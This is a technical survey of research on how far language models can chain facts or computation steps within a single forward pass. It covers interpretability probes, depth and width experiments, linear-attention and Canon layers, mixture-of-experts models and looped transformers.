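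Later experiments suggest that the second fact may never have reached the upper layers in a usable form. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and many two-hop questions built from them. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop questions, so the model saw those facts only on their own. After long training, the model could use one of these isolated facts as the first hop of a new question, but it never learned to use one as the second hop, even though it knew the fact.

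The first hop worked in both cases, and the bridge entity was present by layer 5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the entity's hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact, the fully trained model usually still answered correctly. The failure occurred in the layers above. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. Training on single facts therefore doesn't push the upper layers to store the facts, which they need for the second hop.

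Two interventions support this explanation. Training the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens, substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had failed. Making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, which gives the second hop access to every fact available to the first, raised accuracy on those questions to between 84% and 97%.

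An invented world of 2,000 entities is very different from ordinary text, and the training may differ too. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) points out that controlled studies of two-hop questions usually train a model only on the answer token, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Results from one kind of training may not hold for the other.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,302 books and other works whose authors it could name. When a prompt ended in "was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the ten most likely words for 78% of the works. In prompts such as "The person who wrote this book died in", it found the author at the bridge position in at most 0.1% of cases at any layer from 8 to 26. The paper concludes that the model stores the author as something to output,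 not in a form that a later lookup can use.

The 0.1% figure may exaggerate the problem, because Biran and colleagues found that Patchscopes could recover bridge entities from early layers where the logit lens could not. In the same paper, replacing the hidden state at the bridge position with the one the model has when it reads the author's name raised two-hop accuracy from 27% to 39%. So a poorly formed bridge causes some of the failures, but the model still got most questions wrong when it had a good one.

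### Changing the intermediate answer

Patching can also show whether a model that answers correctly actually uses the bridge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model and mapped how its features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) influenced one another. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas helped to produce "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The map also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

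The same work found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. This took less sequential work than adding digit by digit, as a person does. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model had candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" active before it began the second line.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies newer Claude models with a probe called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the hidden state would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later in the text. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction in the hidden state. The researchers can then read which words are active, or swap one for another.

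For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

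Gurnee and colleagues built a fuller representation of each intermediate answer and divided it into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The part in words made up only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the final answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant words fixed. Researchers can therefore sometimes read a step that the model never writes down. However, the lens only covers concepts that fit into a single token, and the swaps fail often enough that the lens can't serve as a complete record.

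Opus 4.5 also completed a longer calculation in one pass, correctly answering "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The lens showed 21 reaching the top rank about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that order. This is direct evidence that the model performed three dependent operations between two output tokens.

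The spacing between steps allows a very rough estimate of how many might fit in one pass. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows meaningful content between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. If Opus 4.5 is similar and every step takes 8% of the depth, six or seven steps would fit in that range. One sum isn't enough to establish this number, and a lookup may take more layers than a multiplication.

The lens also showed the model planning several tokens ahead. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model had "fight" active at the start of the next line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned rhyme was already shaping the line before the model reached it.

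Finally, the researchers suppressed the ten most active words at each position, except any word the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to almost zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely fell. On school mathematics problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which suggests that writing out steps can replace computation that would otherwise have to happen in the hidden states.

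### Memorised pairs and other shortcuts

A model might have memorised the link between *Imagine* and Yoko Ono without ever identifying Lennon. Biran and colleagues tested for this by removing part of the question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", they discarded the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions. The share was probably higher among questions the models could answer, since a question was discarded only if the model gave the right answer to a shortened version.

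Removing these questions doesn't rule out every shortcut. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly and found two patterns. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. Most examples clearly followed one pattern or the other, and which one they followed had little relation to accuracy.

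A different probe and a patching experiment gave similar results, which suggests that the logit lens didn't simply miss the director. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the geometry of the model's word vectors better predicts the strength of the bridge's trace. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to any input's representation brings it close to the right answer's representation. The bridge left a weaker trace in tasks that fitted this description more closely (r² = 0.65). The model can apparently learn some two-step relations as a single step without memorising each pair separately.

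The exchanges in Claude are harder to explain as shortcuts. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer, which should not have happened if the model had simply memorised that web-spinning animals have eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues also found that exchanging the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answer. The two should take effect at the same depth if the first works only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8". The model therefore does work through the intermediate step on many of these questions. Where an exchange fails, the model may have taken a direct route, or the lens may have captured the intermediate poorly.

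### How many hops recent models manage

Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score shows that a recent model can answer two-hop questions immediately when they concern familiar subjects like spiders and countries. But familiar facts are also the most likely to appear together in training data. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test for large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with their reasoning modes turned off.

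The test used chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with relations such as director, founder, father and birth year. It excluded a chain if Wikidata directly linked any two entities that weren't neighbours in it, or if one entity's name contained the name of a later entity. Each model was tested only on chains whose individual facts it had already answered correctly. In one version the models relied on memory, and in another the prompt stated the facts with invented names, among 16 irrelevant chains.

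From memory, the models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, but none answered more than 12% of questions with four or more hops. If the best model had completed each additional hop 64% of the time, it would have answered about 26% of the four-hop questions. Later hops therefore seem harder than earlier ones, as one would expect if the pass were running out of layers that hold the right facts. The models may have used shortcuts even on some two-hop questions, because two names can appear together in text without being linked in Wikidata.

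With the facts in the prompt, all three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. The difference between these results and those for facts recalled from memory fits the explanation based on layers, because attention can fetch a fact in the prompt at many depths, whereas a fact in the weights may be usable only in certain layers.

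The models correctly answered 36% to 71% of the six-hop questions when the prompt gave the facts with their real names. They answered 4% to 29% when the prompt used invented names, and 2% to 6% when they had to recall the facts from memory. The higher scores with real names in the prompt may come partly from guessing, since the models can use those names as clues to which people, places and dates belong together.

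The models did far worse on random graphs. Detkov and colleagues gave them a list of connections among 50 to 60 points with meaningless two-letter names, each connected to about three others. The three models could almost always name a point's neighbour, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time and one exactly three steps away 12% to 24% of the time. In such a graph, roughly one point in seven is two steps away and one in four is three steps away, so the three-step scores are no better than random guessing. The task may be so much harder than following one labelled chain because it offers several paths and requires the model to exclude points it could reach more directly.

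Combining facts in the prompt isn't automatic either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on as many as a trillion tokens and gave them a very simple test. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, named one of the first three who was born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing scores 33%. Only the 8B transformers did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text mostly removed their advantage. The much larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested did a similar task easily, although they differ from the 8B models in training as well as size.

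### How far ahead hidden states reach

A model that can plan a rhyme several words ahead might also compute the answer to a problem before it starts writing its chain of thought. To look for signs of this, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small probes to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the chain's total length from two models' hidden states at every position in the chain. One model was Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. The other was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had trained with reinforcement learning on the study's 12 tasks to make its reasoning as direct as possible.

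One task was parity, which meant deciding whether a given digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models wrote out a running count, and the probes did no better than chance until the count was finished.

| Digits left to count | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 52% |
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 0 | 97% | 94% |

Even with one digit left, when the answer was one small step away and the digit was already in the prompt, the hidden states showed no sign of the answer. Depth alone is unlikely to explain this, because He and colleagues' four-layer transformers usually solved parity in a single pass. The models in this study had learned to count in writing, and apparently computed nothing further in advance.

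The results were similar for a task that required following connections around a loop. For questions about common sense and general knowledge, however, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it skipped the chain, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than finished reasoning. A probe can miss information the model holds in another form, but the sharp rise at the end of the count shows this one could find the answer once the model had it.

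The models didn't plan much of the wording of their chains either. In the 7B model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined after that. The probes predicted the length of the chain well only where it could be inferred from the length of the question, as in parity. The planned rhyme is consistent with these results, because storing one word for the length of a line takes much less computation than working out the result of steps the model hasn't yet taken.

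Xu and colleagues also used the early signal to decide when a model could skip its chain. If the probe was confident about the answer within the first five tokens, the model answered immediately. Qwen3-32B skipped 16.2% of the chains on a common-sense test and none on parity, with almost no loss of accuracy overall. Averaged over all 12 tasks, it skipped only 2.8%.

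## Depth, width and model size

A designer with a fixed number of weights has to choose between more layers and wider ones. A standard transformer layer of width d, meaning that its hidden states have d numbers, contains about 12d² weights, so a model with L layers has about 12Ld², not counting the table of token vectors. Halving the width allows four times as many layers for the same number of weights, and only adding layers increases the number of serial steps in a forward pass.

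### Deep and narrow models against shallow and wide ones

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared ten small transformers of different shapes in Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier paper in the series that includes the birth-year test. They trained each one from scratch on computer-generated problems in the style of school mathematics. Each problem defines up to 28 quantities in terms of one another, in shuffled order. For example, the number of backpacks in each film studio might equal the sum of two other quantities. The model must find one of these quantities. The training solutions calculate only the quantities needed for the answer, one operation at a time.

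The models therefore always had a chain of thought. Problems in the easier set took up to 15 operations in training and 23 in testing, and those in the harder set took up to 21 in training and 32 in testing. No solution pattern appeared in both training and testing. By the formula above, the smaller models have 79 to 88 million weights in their layers and the larger ones have 166 to 177 million.

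| Layers | Width, smaller models | Average accuracy | Width, larger models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

Going from four layers to eight at the same size raised average accuracy by 18 points, while doubling the size of the four-layer model lowered it slightly. The contrast is greatest on the longest problems. On 32-operation problems with the question at the end, the larger four-layer model solved 27%, while the smaller 20-layer model, with less than half the weights, solved 87%. Beyond eight layers the gains are much smaller, and some of the differences between neighbouring rows may be noise.

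Depth matters so much, even when the model can write its steps down, apparently because the model has to plan before it writes. To write a solution with no unnecessary calculations, it has to know before the first one which quantities the answer depends on, and the training solutions never state this. Ye and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model had identified a quantity as necessary. In a 20-layer model, early layers identified the quantities closest to the question, and later layers identified those up to eight dependency links away. The model seems to trace the dependencies backwards from the question, layer by layer, before it writes anything.

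Xu and colleagues found no such work in advance when their models counted digits, but a model can start a running count without a plan. The amount of hidden computation therefore depends partly on what the written solution leaves out. Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained to also write down the backward search would need less depth. They also warn against equating links with layers, since one layer may handle more than one.

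Earlier research had suggested that the balance of depth and width hardly matters. Ye and colleagues cite an OpenAI scaling study, which found that a model's average prediction error depends mostly on its size, and work showing that even two-layer transformers store facts as well as deeper ones of the same size. They think ordinary text contains too little mathematical reasoning for the effect of depth to show up in the average error. This would reconcile the findings, though their own experiments used only synthetic problems.

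Evidence from other tasks mostly favours depth. Adding layers let Merrill and Sabharwal's models follow much longer sequences of shuffles than adding width did. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the number of layers predicted benchmark scores across 132 open base models, even after they controlled for other aspects of scale. They also cite a contrary finding by Petty and colleagues that extra depth did not help models handle new combinations of familiar parts.

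Repeating layers also adds depth without adding weights. Chen (2026) reports in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* that, on two sequence tasks, a model with one repeated block came within two points of ordinary transformers with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters.

### What more parameters do by themselves

More weights let a model store more facts, but inferring new facts from them is a separate ability. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how this ability changes with size by training transformers of many sizes on a knowledge graph, a collection of facts such as "A is the father of B". It then tested the models on facts that were missing from training but followed from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The models picked each answer from ten options without writing any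 steps.

One of the graphs was FB15K-237, a real collection of 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities. Larger models always fitted the training facts better, but with long enough training, the error on the missing facts first fell with model size and then rose. The larger models were overfitting, or learning the particular training facts at the expense of the patterns connecting them.

Wang, Tan and colleagues compared each model at its best point in training and found that larger models could match the best result but didn't improve on it, so the results don't show that larger models reason worse in general. For a given graph, the smallest sufficient model size settled at a stable value as training continued.

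The researchers then built synthetic graphs to find out what determines this size. Adding facts, entities or types of relation raised it, while changing the number of logical rules had little effect. They summarise a graph's complexity as its graph search entropy:

H(G) = N × (log λ + Hʳ)

Here N is the number of entities, λ measures how quickly the number of possible routes grows with their length, and Hʳ is the uncertainty about which type of relation comes next on a random walk. The smallest sufficient model size grew roughly linearly with this quantity (R² = 0.85), at about 124 parameters per bit. The result for FB15K-237 also fell close to this line.

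That works out at 0.008 bits per parameter, compared with an earlier estimate that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The 250-fold difference suggests that reasoning over facts takes far more capacity than storing them, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures the uncertainty of travelling through the graph and the second measures the information in the facts themselves. The cleanest results also came from entities with random numbers for names, which gave the models no hints from language.

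Wang, Tan and colleagues' experiment is also limited as evidence about how many steps fit in a pass, because they changed width and depth together as they scaled the models and so can't tell which of the two the smallest models lacked. They do show that the data determines the size at which adding parameters stops helping. Something similar may explain why Khandelwal and Pavlick's compositionality gap barely narrowed between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3, although those models were trained on far more varied text.

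### Measuring effective depth

In a model with 80 layers, the longest chain of steps that build on one another may be shorter than 80. Effective depth is a rough term for the number of layers whose results later computation builds on. Csordás and colleagues studied it mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and used ten school mathematics problems for most of their measurements.

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so its contribution is the state after the layer minus the state before it. The size of this contribution relative to the hidden state dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Its direction changed at the same point, with many layers in the first half partly cancelling what was already in the hidden state and those in the second half mostly reinforcing it.

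Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time over the first part of a text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model's layers made almost no difference to those positions, except for a few layers at the very top. But when they skipped layers at every position, the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the next token. From the middle layers onwards, the logit lens's top-ranked words also began to match the model's final prediction. The researchers concluded that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the probabilities for the next token.

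If a model used more layers for harder questions, its important layers should lie deeper when a question has more hops. To test this, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score,

d = Σ (l × eₗ) ÷ Σ eₗ

where l is the number of a layer and eₗ is its effect on later positions. A model in which only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, would score 20. The score did not rise with the number of hops in a question or with the difficulty of a mathematics problem, in samples of 20 questions per level.

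"Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?" compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 48-layer 14B version. Linear formulas predicted the hidden states at each layer of the larger model best when they used the smaller model's layer at the same relative depth. The larger model therefore seems to spread a similar computation over more layers.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended this work to more model sizes, and to models trained to write long chains of thought, in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* They turned the earlier methods into three numerical measures. The first is the layer at which contributions switch from cancelling the hidden state to reinforcing it. The other two, which use the logit lens, are the layer at which the distance between the predicted probabilities and the final ones falls to half its maximum, and the layer at which the top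 five words first overlap with the final five by more than 30%. The table gives each as a share of all layers, measured on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

| Qwen2.5 size and training | Layers | Switch in direction | Distance from final probabilities | Overlap of top five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1.5B, long chains | 28 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
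| 7B, instruction-tuned | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 7B, long chains | 28 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 14B, long chains | 48 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 32B, long chains | 64 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The share of effective layers stays in roughly the same range as models grow, so larger models have more effective layers but also more ineffective ones. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so comparing them tests the effect of width, which made no difference by the first measure. The models trained on long chains scored no higher than the instruction-tuned ones. Hu and colleagues infer that training on long chains improves reasoning over many tokens without deepening the computation behind each one.

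Problem difficulty also had little effect. In the 14B models, the switch in direction came three to five layers later on GSM8K than on a common-sense test, but no later on AIME competition problems than on GSM8K.

These measures are crude. The effective share ranges from about 60% to 97% depending on the definition, and one value of 0.07 is clearly an artefact. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens versions in particular are unstable.

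### Whether the later layers are spare capacity

The measurements don't establish that a third or more of a model's layers are idle and could perform further steps. Late layers affect the next token about as much as early ones, and Csordás and colleagues cite work in which removing half of a model's layers hardly affected its answers to knowledge questions but made it worse at mathematics.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of layers: those that build new features out of earlier ones, those that make small refinements along a smooth path, and those that act like an ensemble, whose errors average out. More layers of any kind can improve text prediction, but only the first kind lets a deeper model complete a longer chain of distinct lookups. This may be why depth predicts benchmark scores even though effective depth barely changes with the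 question.

A flat depth score is also compatible with some multi-step reasoning. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could read the answer to a two-hop question by about layer 14 of 32 on average, so both hops often fit into the first half of the layers. When a model writes a chain of thought, a harder problem may need more tokens without any single token being harder to compute.

Late layers sometimes do more than refine. When Claude Opus 4.5 did an arithmetic calculation, its intermediate results appeared one after another in the last third of the layers. This was a single calculation in a different model, but it shows that dependent steps can occur late in a pass.

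Training seems to affect how models use their depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, and all the models used more layers for deeper steps. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not produce this pattern. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also found that models adapted their depth use somewhat on a relational reasoning task. The evidence was strongest in models trained under fewer constraints, which reached plausible predictions earlier on easier questions.

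Stopping a model early can exaggerate how much its layers contribute. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studied a 543-million-parameter model that applies its reasoning blocks eight times. After fine-tuning, its next-token accuracy rose steadily from 59.6% with one application to 71.5% with all eight, but the paper attributes most of the improvement to causes other than useful depth. The output step has probably learned to decode only finished hidden states, so it may fail to decode an unfinished one that already contains the answer. The logit lens has the same weakness.

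The later layers are therefore best seen as capacity that training has not used for longer chains of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that one obstacle is that an upper layer can't look up a second fact if training never stored that fact there.

### Linear layers, state tracking and retrieval

Designers can also replace attention. Attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory and its cost per token grow with the text. Linear layers, and the closely related state-space layers, compress the past into a memory of fixed size. In gated linear attention (GLA), this memory is a matrix S, which the layer updates after each token:

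Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The factors in αₜ fade the old contents, and the second term stores the value vₜ under the key kₜ. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first checks what the memory already returns for that key, then writes only the correction:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

A thousand updates in these layers don't provide a thousand steps of unavoidable serial depth, even though each update starts from the previous one. Both kinds of update multiply S by one matrix and add another, and two updates in a row combine into a single update of the same form. A computer can therefore merge updates in pairs, as it can merge successive shuffles of a set of objects, and finish n updates in about log₂ n rounds. This makes training fast.

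GLA and GDN differ in how an update can change the old memory. GLA only rescales each column, and rescalings have the same combined effect in any order, unlike shuffles. GDN multiplies the old memory by αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ), which mixes columns, so the order matters. With αₜ = 1, βₜ = 2 and a suitable key of length one, this would swap two columns exactly. But the usual version keeps βₜ between 0 and 1. At βₜ = 1, the same key replaces both columns with their average, which destroys the information about which was which. This argument covers only a single update, and a trained model with many layers may still track short sequences by other means.

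Retrieval is easier to compare, because Allen-Zhu tested it in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. He trained 16 transformers and 48 linear or state-space models from scratch. They had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and trained on one trillion tokens, or two trillion for some of the smallest transformers. The other 48 models used GLA5 or GDN2, his improved versions of the two designs above, or Mamba2, a state-space design. All three designs had the same amount of memory and the same division of parameters.

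In the retrieval test, the prompt stated the birth years of five people and asked for one of them. Every model scored at least 99% when the prompt contained nothing else. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, but the linear models scored as low as 72.5% at 1.3B parameters and between 94.9% and 98.2% at 8B. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8B linear model scored 68.2%, while both 8B transformers scored above 97%.

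Five names and years would easily fit in the linear models' memory, so Allen-Zhu attributes the failures to what the models learned rather than to limited memory. He says much longer training or better data might fix the failures. The common needle-in-a-haystack test doesn't detect this problem because it hides one conspicuous sentence, which even a linear model learns to keep. At 500 tokens, all the models he compared scored at least 99.4% on that test. Weak retrieval could also make a written chain of reasoning less useful, since a model has to find its earlier results to build on them.

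### Canon layers and the 64 runs

Half of the 64 models contained Canon layers, a small addition that Allen-Zhu designed himself. A Canon layer mixes each hidden state with those at the three preceding positions:

h′ₜ = w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

The symbol ⊙ means that the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own learned weight. In practice, the mixing layer adds this mixture to the original hidden state. Each transformer layer can include mixing layers in up to four places, before and within both the attention and the MLP. All four together add at most 0.15% to the model's parameters.

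Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later. To predict that B comes next, an ordinary transformer uses attention in one layer to copy information about A into B's position, and attention in a later layer to find that position. A Canon layer can do the copying directly. In earlier experiments with small models, Allen-Zhu found that most of the benefit for multi-hop reasoning came from Canon layers higher in the network, which helped the models learn one hop, then two, and so on.

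The table shows some results for the 8B models. The first column is the average over 13 tests of knowledge and common sense. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BabiLong consists of simple reasoning tasks hidden in long texts.

| 8B model | 13 standard tests | MMLU | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 60.6 | 51.3 |
| Transformer with Canon | 67.7 | 62.4 | 55.3 |
| Mamba2 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 39.2 |
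| Mamba2 with Canon | 67.2 | 61.6 | 42.3 |
| GLA5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 44.8 |
| GLA5 with Canon | 68.0 | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| GDN2 | 68.0 | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| GDN2 with Canon | 68.2 | 64.0 | 44.8 |

The linear models match or beat the transformers on the standard tests, but those tests don't show the linear models' weakness at retrieval. Across all sizes, Canon raised the transformers' MMLU scores by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and the 8B version reached the ordinary model's final score with about 28% fewer training tokens. The transformers with Canon also used a reduced form of position encoding, so these gains are for the two changes combined. Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate separately for the ordinary models, which makes it less likely that the baseline was unfairly weak, but each setting had only two or three runs.

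Canon also cut the gap between GLA5 and GDN2 on the standard average from as much as 1.1 points to at most 0.3. Allen-Zhu suspects that GDN's more elaborate update helped mainly by moving information between neighbouring tokens.

None of these changes produced reliable two-hop reasoning. Even with prompts of about 100 tokens, only the 8B transformers clearly beat the 33.3% expected from guessing on the two-hop birth-year test, scoring about 50%. Changing the wording or the kind of fact made no difference, and neither did using hybrid models that combined attention with linear layers, although Allen-Zhu doesn't publish the details of those runs.

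This is a reason not to treat benchmark gains as evidence of more reasoning per pass. The result also doesn't show that the architectures are equally capable of such reasoning, because nearly every model failed the test, so it can't rank them. In Allen-Zhu's earlier synthetic experiments, which included multi-hop examples throughout training, a small transformer with Canon quickly became almost perfect at multi-hop retrieval. Linear models trained on the same data struggled to reach 99% even on one or two hops. He therefore recommends including simple reasoning examples in training data from early on.

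### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models add weights without adding layers. If storing facts depends mainly on total size and chaining them depends more on depth, extra experts should improve recall more than multi-step reasoning. A proper test would compare models with the same number of layers but different numbers of experts, and score them separately on recalling single facts and on chaining several together.

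Detkov and colleagues tested DeepSeek and Kimi models, which are mixtures of experts, and found that they often failed to combine facts that they could recall one by one. But models without experts have the same gap, so the result doesn't show that experts cause it or make it worse.

Mixture-of-experts layers may also affect how a model uses its depth. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, found that depth became less efficient with scale, but less so in a family of sparse models. Protein sequences have no obvious reasoning steps, so the finding may not apply to questions in language.

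Csordás and colleagues tested MoEUT, which combines experts with layers that share their weights, on mathematics problems longer than those in training. When trained to predict both questions and answers, MoEUT solved 36% of one type of problem and a standard transformer solved 41%. When trained to predict only the answers, MoEUT solved 63% and the standard transformer 48%. MoEUT also used more of its depth, but the researchers attribute this to the shared weights, which make knowledge from early layers available in later ones. The training method mattered too, since changing it reversed which model did better without any change to either architecture.

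## Looped models and hidden-state feedback

MoEUT belongs to a family called looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each token. A second approach leaves the layers as they are but feeds the model's final hidden state back in as its next input, in place of a written token. Both add dependent steps between output tokens, and people can't read these steps because they produce no text.

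### Running the same layers again

A typical looped model has three parts. The first layers, called the prelude, turn the tokens into hidden states x. A block of middle layers, B, then updates a second set of hidden states h, R times in a row:

hₜ₊₁ = B(hₜ, x)

The last layers, called the coda, turn the final h into scores for the next token. The initial h is commonly zeros or random noise, according to *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026). Some designs supply x only on the first run, and others supply it on every run.

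The number of layers the model applies in sequence is

prelude + R × block + coda

A model with two prelude layers, a four-layer block repeated R = 4 times and two coda layers applies 20 layers in sequence but stores the weights of only eight.

Looping also loosens the rule that information never moves down to lower layers. In the second loop, the lower layers can read what the upper layers computed at earlier positions in the first loop. If the upper layers identify "bank" as a river bank, the lower layers could use that meaning one loop later.

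*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop adds the time of a full run through the block. Standard software also stores separate keys and values for every layer in every loop, so four loops need about four times as much memory as one for the same text.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) connect looping to chain of thought in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. A model writing a chain of thought also runs in a loop, adding one token each time. A looped model can instead update the hidden states at many positions at once. In their experiments, looped models were worse than ordinary models with the same compute at predicting text and recalling facts, but matched or beat them on reasoning tests.

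In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) applied the idea at a larger scale with Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained on 800 billion tokens. For each batch of text, they drew the number of loops at random, ran the block that many times and measured the error in predicting the next token, so the training needed no worked solutions. They adjusted the weights by tracing the error back through only the last few loops, because tracing it through every loop takes much more memory and time.

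Huginn can run up to 50 loops per token. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with more loops, sometimes dramatically, up to the point where it used as much computation per token as a 50-billion-parameter model. This doesn't mean that it performs as well as a model of that size. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad cite Geiping and colleagues' own estimate that training Huginn can take as much raw computation as training an ordinary model ten times larger.

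### Learning when to stop

Running every token through the same number of loops wastes work on easy ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe Ouro, a family of open models that can stop early. After each loop, a small component called the exit gate turns the hidden state into a probability λₜ of stopping at that point. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is

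p(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop takes whatever probability is left. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three of four loops. The probabilities of stopping at each loop are then 0.10, 0.27, 0.38 and 0.25. Whoever runs the model sets a threshold, and the model stops at the first loop where the running total reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, this token gets three loops, because the total is 0.37 after the second and 0.75 after the third.

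The gate learns in two stages. In the first, the model predicts the next token after every loop, and training minimises

Σ p(t) × ℓ(t) − β × H(p)

where ℓ(t) is the prediction error after loop t, H(p) measures how evenly the stopping probabilities are spread, and β sets how much the spread matters. Without the second term, the gate would drift towards always using every loop. Later loops tend to predict slightly better, so they attract more probability, which gives them more training and makes them better still.

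In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and train only the gate. For each token, they calculate how much the latest loop reduced the prediction error and convert this into a target probability of continuing:

target = σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. Any loop that doesn't help gives 0.44, because the method counts negative improvements as zero. The gate therefore gets a firm signal to continue but only a weak one to stop, although the running total will still reach most thresholds after a few useless loops.

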